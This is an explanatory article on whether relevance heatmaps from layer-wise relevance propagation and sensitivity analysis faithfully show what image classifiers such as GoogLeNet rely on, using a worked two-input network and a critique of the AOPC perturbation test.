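# Do relevance heatmaps show what an image classifier relies on? Tests of layer-wise relevance propagation and sensitivity analysis

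## What relevance maps measure and what causal importance means

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as rooster, volcano or coffee cup. Most classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional neural networks, which learn millions of numerical weights from labelled photographs. Inspecting those weights does not reveal why a particular photograph scored high for "rooster". Explanation methods are meant to explain the result for one photograph at a time by giving every pixel a score. A relevance map, or heatmap, displays the pixel scores as an image.

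Two such methods are sensitivity analysis and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by how much a small change in its value changes the class score. LRP divides the class score itself among the pixels by passing it backwards through the network, layer by layer. People read both kinds of map as showing what the classifier relied on. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, show a map of a rooster photograph with the red comb and wattle highlighted, and take these to be the basis of the decision.

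That reading could be right, but it doesn't follow from how the two methods compute the maps. They measure different quantities, and neither measures the effect of removing a pixel. A network with two inputs is enough to show that all three quantities can differ.

### From pixels to a class score

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the activations $a_j$ of the layer below by weights $w_{jk}$, adds a bias $b_k$, and usually sets negative results to zero:

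$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

The function $\max(0, z)$ is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. In a convolutional layer, each unit connects only to a small patch of the layer below, and all patches share the same weights. The top layer produces one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax then turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$. The distinction between logits and probabilities matters for explanation because a class's probability can fall while its logit stays the same, if another class's logit rises. Below, $f$ is the class score before the softmax.

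Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced GoogLeNet, the network used in the 2017 comparison of the two methods, in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). It won that year's ImageNet challenge, in which entrants sorted photographs into 1,000 classes after training on about 1.2 million examples. The winning entry averaged seven networks over 144 crops of each image, and the right label was missing from its five best guesses 6.67% of the time. With a single network and a single crop, that error rate was 10.07%. Heatmaps explain a single network, so the 10.07% figure is the better guide to the accuracy of the network being explained.

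GoogLeNet takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 numbers) with the mean colour subtracted, so a zero in its input stands for an average value, not black. Early convolutions and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, shrink the image to a grid of 28 × 28 positions. Nine Inception modules follow. Each runs 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 convolutions in parallel with a max-pooling branch and stacks the results. Extra 1 × 1 convolutions reduce the number of channels before the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 convolutions. The first module turns 192 channels into 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256. The last module outputs a grid of 7 × 7 positions with 1,024 channels at each.

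Global average pooling then replaces each channel with its mean over the 49 positions, and one dense layer, in which every unit connects to every input, turns the 1,024 means into 1,000 class scores. The top of GoogLeNet is therefore a weighted sum, and whatever makes its scores hard to explain comes from earlier layers. The network has 22 layers, counting only those with weights. Two auxiliary classifiers, attached to middle layers to help training, are not used afterwards.

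One component that matters for LRP does not appear in the 2014 paper's table of layers. A configuration file for GoogLeNet on a website of MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, lists two local response normalisation layers, one after the first pooling step and one after the second stage of convolutions. Such a layer divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations around it. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, write it as

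$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\right)^c}$$

This is not a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, and the basic LRP rules do not cover it.

Several later tests use Inception v3 instead, and results from one network need not carry over to the other. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) kept the parallel branches but replaced large filters with chains of small ones, using two 3 × 3 convolutions in place of a 5 × 5, or a 1 × 7 followed by a 7 × 1. An intermediate network in *Batch Normalization* (2015) had already made the first of these changes. Inception v3 takes a larger image, 299 × 299 pixels, and has 42 layers and just under 25 million weights. Its top-five error with one crop is 5.6%. It also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by statistics that stay fixed after training. At test time this is just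 one more multiplication and addition, so it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. GoogLeNet's local response normalisation cannot be merged this way, because its divisor depends on the image.

### Sensitivity analysis and gradient times input

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, with every bias equal to zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = h_1 - h_2$$

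For the input $x = (2, 1)$, the hidden units are $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, and the output is $f = 2$. The inputs can represent two pixels, and $f$ the score for "rooster".

Sensitivity analysis reached image networks with *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which obtains the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel from a single backward pass. The score of input $i$ is the size of that derivative:

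$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Both hidden units are active at (2, 1), so near this point $f = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$. The derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 and 2, so sensitivity analysis gives the scores (0, 2). *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) squares the derivatives instead, which gives (0, 4). Squaring does not change the ranking, but it exaggerates the contrast between the scores.

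The scores (0, 2) add up to $f$ only by coincidence. Doubling both inputs to (4, 2) doubles the output to 4 but leaves the derivatives, and therefore the sensitivity scores, unchanged. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference by noting that sensitivity analysis shows what would make an image more or less a car, but not what makes it a car.

For a photograph, those questions can have very different answers. In the rooster picture, yellow flowers hide part of the bird. Samek and colleagues point out that changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and raise the score, so these pixels can have high sensitivity even though flowers are not evidence of a rooster. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give the similar example of an empty street behind a motor scooter.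 The street pixels can also have high sensitivity, because painting something like a motorbike onto them would raise the score for "scooter".

Gradient times input brings the pixel's own value into the account:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For the small network, multiplying each input by its gradient gives (2 × 0, 1 × 2) = (0, 2) at (2, 1) and (0, 4) at (4, 2), so these scores follow the output. The reason for multiplying by the input is clearest for a linear classifier $f = \sum_i x_i w_i$. Sensitivity analysis returns $|w_i|$ or $w_i^2$ whether or not the feature is in the image, whereas the product $x_i w_i$ is large only if the feature is present and the classifier responds to it. In a ReLU network without biases, the products of input and gradient sum exactly to $f$.

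### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started from that sum and made it a requirement. The relevance scores of each layer must add up to the output:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_i R_i$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation conserves relevance. It gives the output unit a relevance of $f$, then distributes all of each unit's relevance among the units that feed it. A unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the units above. Similarly, the current flowing into a junction in an electrical circuit equals the current flowing out.

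Conservation alone does not guarantee meaningful relevance scores, as Bach and colleagues showed with a linear classifier. Their counterexample divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. At the top of the small network, where $h_1$ contributes +3 and $h_2$ contributes −1, this rule gives $h_1$ a relevance of 1.5 and $h_2$ a relevance of 0.5. These add up to the output of 2, as conservation requires, but $h_2$ now counts as evidence for the class even though it only lowers the score. LRP is therefore a family of methods with different sharing rules, and a claim about LRP is incomplete unless it specifies the rule.

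The simplest rule, LRP-0, shares relevance in proportion to signed contributions. Write $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$ for the total that reaches unit $k$. Then

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

In the small network the output unit has relevance 2 and receives the contributions 3 and −1.

- Unit $h_1$ gets (3/2) × 2 = 3 and unit $h_2$ gets (−1/2) × 2 = −1.
- Unit $h_1$ received 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 and 1.
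- Unit $h_2$ received 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, which total 1. Its relevance of −1 splits into (2/1) × (−1) = −2 and (−1/1) × (−1) = +1.

Input $x_1$ receives a relevance of 2 − 2 = 0 and input $x_2$ receives 1 + 1 = 2. The map is therefore (0, 2), the same as gradient times input, as expected in a ReLU network.

LRP-0 has a practical weakness. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_k$ is close to zero and the shares grow without limit. LRP-epsilon adds a small stabilising term $\varepsilon$ with the sign of $z_k$:

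$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

The stabiliser absorbs some relevance at every unit. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the small network's map becomes (0.11, 1.79), which adds up to 1.90 instead of 2. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it becomes (0.33, 0.83), and over 40% of the output is lost. Biases can absorb relevance too. A unit whose inputs contribute 3 and whose bias contributes 1 passes on only three quarters of its relevance, unless the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, as later write-ups do, so that the inputs receive its share. This loss is a practical concern for GoogLeNet, whose configuration file initialises the biases of its convolutions at 0.2.

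The alpha-beta rule deals with cancellation by keeping positive and negative contributions apart. Write $c_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ for what unit $j$ contributes to unit $k$, and $c_{jk}^+$ and $c_{jk}^-$ for its positive and negative parts. Let $P_k$ be the sum of all the positive parts that reach unit $k$, and $N_k$ the sum of all the negative ones. Then

$$R_j = \sum_k R_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{c_{jk}^+}{P_k} - \beta\, \frac{c_{jk}^-}{N_k} \right), \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

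(The 2015 paper has a plus sign before $\beta$ and the condition $\alpha + \beta = 1$; only the notation differs.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the negative half drops out, and what remains is the z-plus rule:

$$R_j = \sum_k R_k\, \frac{c_{jk}^+}{P_k}$$

In the small network, the output unit has one positive contribution, 3 from $h_1$, so $h_1$ receives the whole relevance of 2 and $h_2$ receives none. The contributions to $h_1$ are 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so these inputs share its relevance two to one, giving the map (1.33, 0.67). This map conserves relevance but ranks the inputs in the opposite order from LRP-0.

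The other common setting, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, gives a third answer, which depends on how an undefined term is handled. The output unit gives $h_1$ a relevance of 4 and $h_2$ a relevance of −2. But $h_1$ has no negative contributions, so its $\beta$ term is zero divided by zero. If a stabilising term turns this into zero, $h_1$ receives 4 but passes on 8, and conservation fails. If $h_1$ instead passes on exactly what it received, the map is (−1.33, 3.33), and $x_1$ now counts as evidence against the class.

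Researchers have chosen the setting largely by experience. Samek and colleagues (2016) recommend $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ for its "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". Montavon and colleagues report that this setting worked well on CaffeNet, an older and shallower network, while z-plus was more stable on GoogLeNet. They also advise against using LRP to explain networks with many dense layers, where it spreads relevance too thinly. GoogLeNet has only one dense layer.

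Layers without a weighted sum need their own rules, and researchers have proposed more than one for each. For max-pooling, the 2015 method of Bach and colleagues sends all the relevance to the largest activation in the window. Montavon and colleagues prefer to share it in proportion to the activations. For local response normalisation, the 2015 method passes relevance through unchanged. Binder and colleagues instead replace the layer with a linear approximation, under which neighbouring units that suppressed an activation can receive relevance of the opposite sign. A GoogLeNet heatmap therefore depends on at least three choices of rule, as well as on the network and the photograph.

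### Causal importance in the same network

None of the scores so far comes from changing an input and watching what happens. Causal importance does. It is the amount by which the output changes when something else replaces one input and the other inputs stay as they are:

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } r_i)$$

The definition of causal importance includes the replacement $r_i$, so a pixel's causal importance depends on what replaces it.

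In the small network, we replace each removed input with zero. Setting $x_1$ to zero gives the input (0, 1), so $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = \max(0, -1) = 0$ and $f$ falls by 1 to 1. Setting $x_2$ to zero gives (2, 0), so $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 2$ and $f$ falls by 2 to 0. The removal effects are therefore (1, 2).

They add up to 3, although the whole output is only 2 and setting both inputs to zero lowers it by only 2. The reason is that the inputs work together. As long as neither is negative, the network computes

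$$f = x_2 + \min(x_1, x_2)$$

At (2, 1) each term equals 1. The first depends only on $x_2$, but the second depends on both inputs, and removing either one makes it zero. Measuring the two removals separately therefore counts the second term twice. Removing the inputs one after the other avoids the double count, but the result then depends on the order. If $x_1$ is removed first, each removal lowers the output by 1. In the reverse order, removing $x_2$ lowers the output by 2, and removing $x_1$ then changes nothing.

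A conserving map of this prediction must sum to 2, but the removal effects sum to 3, so no such map can reproduce them. At best, it can put the inputs in the right order or get their proportions right.

| Quantity at x = (2, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis, absolute derivative | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitivity analysis, squared derivative | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 | 2 |
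| LRP-0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.79 | 1.90 |
| z-plus rule | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 (h₁ passing on what it received) | −1.33 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Fall in f when the input becomes zero | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The derivative of the output with respect to $x_1$ is zero, but removing $x_1$ halves the output. As $x_1$ falls from 2 to 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ shrink at the same rate, so their difference stays at 2. Below 1, $h_2$ is zero and can shrink no further, so each further reduction of $x_1$ lowers the output by the same amount, until the output reaches 1 at $x_1 = 0$. The derivative at $x_1 = 2$ gives only the local slope, so it doesn't show that the output falls once $x_1$ drops below 1. If $x_1$ were replaced with 1 instead of 0, the output would not change, and the causal importance of $x_1$ would also be zero.

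The same bend makes the gradient jump. At (1.1, 1) the sensitivity scores are (0, 2) and at (0.9, 1) they are (1, 1), although the two points are nearly identical and $f$ differs by only 0.1. Montavon and colleagues criticise gradient-based maps of ReLU networks for such jumps. The z-plus map does not jump here, because it divides $f$ between the inputs in the ratio $x_1 : x_2$.

Although z-plus is smooth, it still ranks the inputs backwards. Input $x_1$ raises both hidden units, and because $h_2$ enters the output with a minus sign, the two effects oppose each other. Input $x_2$ raises $h_1$ and lowers $h_2$, and both effects raise the output. Z-plus leaves out the effects through $h_2$ because it gives $h_2$ no relevance when its contribution to $f$ is negative. That leaves only $h_1 = 2 + 1$, where $x_1$ contributes 2 and therefore gets the larger share. Someone using the z-plus map to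 choose which input to remove would pick the wrong one.

LRP-0 ranks the inputs in the right order, but it gives $x_1$ a score of zero because the contributions of +2 through one hidden unit and −2 through the other cancel. A reader could wrongly conclude that the network ignored $x_1$, when removing it halves the output.

An example with two inputs can show that a rule is capable of failing, but not how often it fails on photographs with 50,176 pixels, where the errors might cancel out or accumulate. Nothing here shows that LRP-0 works better than z-plus on GoogLeNet.

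### Faithfulness, and causes outside the network

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map's scores match the causal importance of the inputs to the network. A defender of LRP might object that the method was never supposed to measure causal importance. LRP divides a score the network has already produced among the inputs, and that division needn't predict how the network would score a different image.

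The objection describes the formulas correctly, but LRP's developers have also tied relevance to a pixel's effect on the output. Binder and colleagues call a pixel highly relevant if giving it a random colour makes the class score drop strongly, which is causal importance with a random replacement. Samek and colleagues concede in their 2016 paper that conservation is not enough for a good decomposition, and they include a pixel's effect on the output among the further criteria. People who use heatmaps in practice, for example to check that a medical classifier responds to the right part of a scan, also assume that the bright region affects the output, since there would otherwise be little point in checking it.

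The standard doesn't specify what should replace the changed pixels, or whether to change them one at a time or in patches. Replacing them with random colours, a constant grey or a plausible continuation of the background can produce different rankings of the same pixels. A map might therefore do well on one version of the test and badly on another.

Causal importance concerns only what changes the network's output, which can differ from what makes its answer true. Samek and colleagues recount a medical example. A model for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma and heart problems were at lower risk than healthy people. This was true in the data, because doctors kept those patients under strict supervision. Asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia, but changing the entry for asthma would change the model's predicted risk. The entry therefore has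 causal importance, and a faithful explanation has to give it a high score. A doctor who saw that score might well call the explanation absurd, although the fault would be in the model.

Photographs pose the same difficulty. Bach and colleagues made maps for an older type of aeroplane classifier, not a neural network, and found that blue sky seemed to count in favour of "aeroplane". Sky is not part of an aeroplane, but the classifier may still have used it. One can test this by recolouring the sky in the image and computing the score again. The result does not depend on how sensible the map looks. A map that highlighted only the fuselage would look right to most viewers, but it would be unfaithful if the score collapsed when the sky was recoloured grey.

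## Perturbing GoogLeNet's images in order of relevance

Recolouring the sky in an aeroplane photograph tests one region chosen by eye. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this kind of test into a procedure that a computer can run on thousands of photographs and that gives each explanation method a single score. In 2017 Samek and colleagues used the procedure to compare LRP with sensitivity analysis on GoogLeNet, and concluded that LRP "objectively provides better explanations". Whether the resulting curves support that conclusion depends on what the procedure measures and which network produced them.

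### The area over the perturbation curve

The test begins with a finished relevance map. A program ranks the patches of the image by relevance, replaces them one at a time with the most relevant first, and computes the class score again after each replacement. If the map is right about which patches matter, the score should fall steeply at the start. Write $x^{(0)}$ for the original image and $x^{(k)}$ for the image with its first $k$ patches replaced. After $L$ replacements, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

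$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. AOPC is the average fall in the score, counting step zero, at which nothing has changed yet. A higher value means that the score fell sooner or further.

The two-input network from the previous section is small enough to test by hand. Its output at (2, 1) is 2, and removing an input again means setting it to zero. LRP-0 ranks $x_2$ first. Removing $x_2$ lowers the output to 0, and it stays at 0 when $x_1$ is removed too. The falls from the original output are 0, 2 and 2, so AOPC is 4/3 (about 1.33). The z-plus rule ranks $x_1$ first, and the output goes from 2 to 1 to 0. The falls are then 0, 1 and 2, so AOPC is 1. LRP-0 has the higher AOPC, as it should, because removing $x_2$ alone lowers the output more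 than removing $x_1$ alone.

Sensitivity analysis, gradient times input and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ also rank $x_2$ first, so they get the same AOPC of 1.33, even though they give $x_1$ zero or negative scores. AOPC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can get the best AOPC even if the sizes and signs of its scores are wrong.

### Three image collections and two networks

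Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections. ILSVRC2012, the 2012 ImageNet challenge set, mostly shows objects, while MIT Places and SUN397 show scenes. For ILSVRC2012 they used the Caffe reference model, or CaffeNet. For both scene collections they used a classifier that the makers of MIT Places had trained on about 2.4 million images from 205 categories. Both networks have the same design, with five convolutional and three dense layers. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016) published a journal version with the same title, set-up and ranking, and neither version tests GoogLeNet.

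At each step they filled a patch of 9 × 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image, with colours drawn from a uniform distribution. The patch size roughly matches the networks' filters. They stopped after 100 steps to limit computing time, since two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores. By then 15.7% of the image had turned to noise, so the test covers only the top of each ranking. They ran the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Every map explained the class the network had predicted, whether or not the prediction was correct.

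The researchers compared a random order with the orders given by three methods. The first was sensitivity analysis, for which they combined the derivatives of a pixel's three colour values into one number. The other two were LRP with the alpha-beta rule, using $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and LRP-epsilon, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.01 and to 100.

The third method was deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus had proposed for convolutional networks. It sends a signal backwards through the same weights as the gradient but treats the ReLUs differently. The gradient signal stops at every unit that was inactive for the image, whereas deconvolution ignores which units were active and sets negative backward signals to zero. The image therefore affects the result only through the max-pooling layers, where deconvolution uses the recorded position of each maximum. The two-input network has no pooling,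 so deconvolution gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal scores whatever their values. It drops the negative signal to $h_2$, and both inputs feed $h_1$ with a weight of 1.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, with LRP-epsilon doing slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution came second, well ahead of random order. Sensitivity analysis came last. Its curve was better than random order in the early steps on MIT Places, but on SUN397 perturbing patches in random order lowered the score more. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers left on dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units. Binder, Samek and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Analyzing and Validating Neural Networks Predictions* that deconvolution and LRP always beat random order but gradients do not.

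Samek and colleagues attribute the failure on SUN397 to the Places classifier having been trained on MIT Places images. They argue that training had not properly shaped the function in the part of the input space where SUN397 photographs lie, so local slopes there are not very informative. This is plausible, since the same network did better on MIT Places, but they did not test it separately. The gap between random order and the other methods was much smaller on both scene collections than on ILSVRC2012. They attribute this to clutter, which spreads evidence over the whole picture.

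LRP-epsilon did much better with $\varepsilon = 100$ than with 0.01, and in further runs $\varepsilon = 1$ beat much larger and much smaller values. A larger $\varepsilon$ absorbs more relevance at every unit, so the best-performing variants were not the ones that conserved relevance best. Conservation, the property that sets LRP apart in theory, is therefore unlikely to explain LRP's lead. The researchers also did not include gradient times input in the comparison, though it is a close relative of LRP-epsilon with a tiny $\varepsilon$.

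The journal version also adds runs with patches of 1 × 1, 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 19 × 19 pixels. LRP-epsilon came first at every size, which is good evidence that its lead does not depend on the 9 × 9 grid. Deconvolution, however, beat sensitivity analysis only with patches of 9 × 9 and 19 × 19. Samek and colleagues suggest that deconvolution maps resemble pictures of the networks' filters, whose kernel size is 11. Destroying a patch about as large as a filter stops the filter from responding, whereas destroying a single pixel hardly affects it.

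The paper also cites the maps' file sizes as supporting evidence. Saved as PNG files, the ILSVRC2012 maps averaged 177 kilobytes for sensitivity analysis, 164 for deconvolution and 154 for LRP. But file size measures only how tidy a map is, and a blank map would produce an even smaller file.

AOPC values from different networks are hard to compare, because AOPC is in the units of the class score. Samek and colleagues called the maps on ILSVRC2012 better because their AOPC was higher, but the network had changed along with the images. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) points out more generally that merely recalibrating a model can change its deletion score. The same caution applies to an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, in which AOPC rose along with a network's accuracy during training. Samek and colleagues suggest that heatmap quality could help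 to judge a network. But if the class scores also grew during training, they had further to fall, and AOPC could have risen even if the maps did not improve.

### The curves for GoogLeNet

The 2017 paper illustrates its comparison with two photographs that GoogLeNet classified correctly, a volcano and a coffee cup. The LRP maps highlight the shape of the mountain and the elliptical form of the cup. The sensitivity maps are noisier and give high scores to plain background such as the sky. Samek and colleagues call the LRP maps subjectively better, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate, since a classifier may well use the sky to recognise a volcano.

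Their perturbation curves are meant to settle the matter objectively. The curves show the average class score over the first 5,040 ILSVRC2012 images, as a fraction of its original value, as uniform noise replaces one 9 × 9 patch after another. A value of 0.8 means that the scores have fallen by 20% on average. The score falls "much faster" when LRP chooses the patches than when sensitivity analysis does. The authors do not quantify the gap or name the LRP rule, and they discuss neither deconvolution nor a random order. Sensitivity analysis had done worse than chance on SUN397, so LRP could beat it here without beating a random order.

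There is also some doubt about which network the curves describe. For more discussion of the experiment, the paper cites the journal version of the earlier study, where the ILSVRC2012 curves belong to CaffeNet. The version that Samek and colleagues published in the *ITU Journal* in October 2017 gives the same reference, as does the 2016 overview in which Samek and colleagues present an ILSVRC2012 curve of their own. The images, their number, the patch size and the noise also match the CaffeNet experiment. The researchers either repeated that experiment on GoogLeNet or redrew the CaffeNet result and placed it under GoogLeNet heatmaps. The paper does name GoogLeNet as the model, and it plots the remaining score where the earlier study plotted AOPC relative to random order. The table follows the paper in attributing the curves to GoogLeNet.

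| Published | Images | Network | LRP rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 and 2016 | ILSVRC2012 | CaffeNet | LRP-epsilon; alpha 2, beta 1 | LRP first, deconvolution second, sensitivity analysis last |
| 2015 and 2016 | MIT Places | MIT Places classifier | LRP-epsilon; alpha 2, beta 1 | Same order; sensitivity analysis above random order at first |
| 2015 and 2016 | SUN397 | MIT Places classifier | LRP-epsilon; alpha 2, beta 1 | Same order; sensitivity analysis below random order |
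| 2017 | ILSVRC2012 | GoogLeNet, as stated | Not named | LRP ahead of sensitivity analysis |

If the 2017 curves do come from CaffeNet, the only evidence for GoogLeNet is a few heatmaps, and it would be risky to assume that the ranking carries over. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight methods on six network architectures and four data sets, and found that the rankings could differ between settings and held steady only across checkpoints of a single training run. Binder and colleagues noticed that LRP maps of animal photographs concentrate more on the face for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet. The unnamed LRP rule could also matter, because the setting that worked well on CaffeNet was not the most stable one on GoogLeNet.

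### One kind of replacement and one order

The perturbation test has an advantage over looking at heatmaps because it changes the input and observes the output, so each fall in the score is a causal effect of replacing a patch with noise. But noise removes what the patch contained and also adds speckle and hard edges that training photographs lack, so part of the fall may be a reaction to an unnatural image. The random-order baseline shows how much noise lowers the score on average, but not whether it lowers the score more in some places than in others.

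An appendix to the preprint compares four replacements on SUN397: uniform noise, noise that imitates the colour statistics of real photographs, the average colour at each position, and a Gaussian blur. Both kinds of noise lowered the score much more than the average colour or the blur did. Samek and colleagues concluded that blurring "fails to remove information". The network could equally have had no need for the fine detail that blurring removes, in which case the flat curve is correct. The appendix used only LRP maps, so it doesn't show whether LRP would still beat sensitivity analysis under a milder replacement.

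The preprint and journal versions of the study justify the noise in opposite ways. The preprint's appendix says that an ideal replacement keeps the image close to natural photographs. The journal version omits that appendix and says that uniform noise has the advantage of testing the classifier on images far from natural ones.

Changing the replacement values can reverse a ranking even when the network, input and maps stay the same. In the two-input network, suppose that $x_1$ averages 0 over many images and $x_2$ averages 1, and that these averages are the replacements. Replacing $x_2$ in the input (2, 1) then changes nothing. The LRP-0 order gives falls of 0, 0 and 1, for an AOPC of 0.33, while the z-plus order gives 0, 1 and 1, for an AOPC of 0.67. The z-plus order now scores higher, although it scored lower in the first test.

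Researchers now treat the replacement as something to vary. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which tests attribution maps for a newer type of image network, chose the mean colour in advance as its main replacement, then repeated the evaluation with a blur. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists the replacement among the choices that such tests are sensitive to, along with the patch size and whether the test tracks the score of the predicted class or the true class.

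The order of removal also limits the test. An image of this size holds roughly 600 patches, and the test covers only 100 of the vast number of combinations that could be removed for each map: the top patch, the top two, the top three and so on. The ranking comes from the intact image and is never updated, although a patch's importance can change once others have been removed.

Suppose that a classifier gives a photograph 3 points for "car" if at least one of two headlights is visible, and 1 more point for a number plate. Removing either headlight alone doesn't change the score, but removing the plate lowers it by 1 point. The plate therefore ranks first under the previous section's definition of causal importance. Removing the plate and then the headlights gives total falls of 0, 1, 1 and 4, and an AOPC of 1.5. Removing both headlights first gives 0, 0, 3 and 4, and an AOPC of 1.75. A map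 that shows every single-patch effect correctly would therefore have a lower AOPC than one that ranks the headlights first.

This problem is not limited to AOPC. Most people would say that the classifier relies on headlights, but removing one patch at a time does not reveal this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes that limit for occlusion, which slides a single blank patch across an otherwise intact image and so never tests the effect of removing several patches together. AOPC tests some combinations, but only those determined by the map's ranking.

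### Whether sensitivity analysis had a fair chance

Samek and colleagues say sensitivity analysis does poorly because it measures something different from relevance. The flowers that hide part of the rooster are correctly given high sensitivity, but filling them with noise uncovers none of the bird. Binder and colleagues likewise call high gradients on the empty street in the scooter picture "a valid explanation". By the researchers' own account, then, the test counts some scores as errors even though they are correct for what sensitivity analysis measures, which leaves open whether the comparison is fair.

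For a linear classifier $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$, one can work out which order gives the highest AOPC. Replacing pixel $i$ with a random value whose mean is $\bar r$ lowers the score, on average, by

$$w_i\,(x_i - \bar r)$$

Uniform noise averages to mid-grey, which is close to the mean colour of photographs. Subtracting the mean from the input sets that colour to zero, so $\bar r$ is roughly zero and the expected fall is roughly $w_i x_i$. LRP-0 gives the pixel this same score, while sensitivity analysis gives it $|w_i|$. In the linear case, LRP-0 therefore ranks pixels in nearly the best possible order, and sensitivity analysis can do better only by chance.

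Sensitivity analysis would do best on a test that changed each chosen pixel by at most a tiny amount $\delta$, in whichever direction lowers the score. To a first approximation, the largest fall from changing $n$ pixels is $\delta$ times the sum of the $n$ largest absolute derivatives, so no order can lower the score more than ranking pixels by absolute derivative, as sensitivity analysis does. Such changes matter in practice because small coordinated changes to a whole image can flip a classifier's answer. Samek and colleagues note that their result does not contradict this, because they were looking for regions where almost any change would destroy the prediction.

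They also deny that the test gives LRP an artificial advantage, since it doesn't use conservation. They argue that the set-up slightly disfavours LRP, which they designed for two-class problems where a score of zero means maximal uncertainty, unlike in a network with hundreds of classes. They are right about conservation, but the linear case shows a closer link between the test and LRP-0. Both compare the image with something neutral, while sensitivity analysis compares it with a nearly identical image.

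LRP may also have benefited from having signed scores. Samek and colleagues ranked patches by these scores, so LRP maps with negative scores placed patches with evidence against the class at the bottom of the ranking. Sensitivity analysis has no negative scores, so it can rank such a patch near the top, and replacing the patch may then raise the class score. Ranking patches by absolute relevance would remove this advantage. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) ranks this way in an AOPC test of LRP on networks that read brain recordings, because its maps combine decisions about several classes.

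Still, the outcome on photographs was not guaranteed. CaffeNet is far from linear, and deconvolution beat sensitivity analysis on 9 × 9 patches without decomposing the score or multiplying by pixel values. Sensitivity analysis also did worse than chance on SUN397, and the fact that it measures something else does not fully explain this. An ordering unrelated to the effect of noise should do about as well as chance, so sensitivity analysis must have favoured patches whose replacement lowered the score less than average.

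Fairness depends on how people use the maps. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyse eight measures of faithfulness, including AOPC, and argue that a set of scores does not determine which claim about the model one should test. In their example, a model has four features and a score of 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. A map with those values correctly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But removing its top two features together lowers the score by 14, while removing the other two lowers it by 19. A measure based on removing two features at once therefore gives a higher score to a map that ranks the weakest pair first. AOPC over the same two steps favours the first map, by 8.67 to 7, because it also counts the fall after the first removal.

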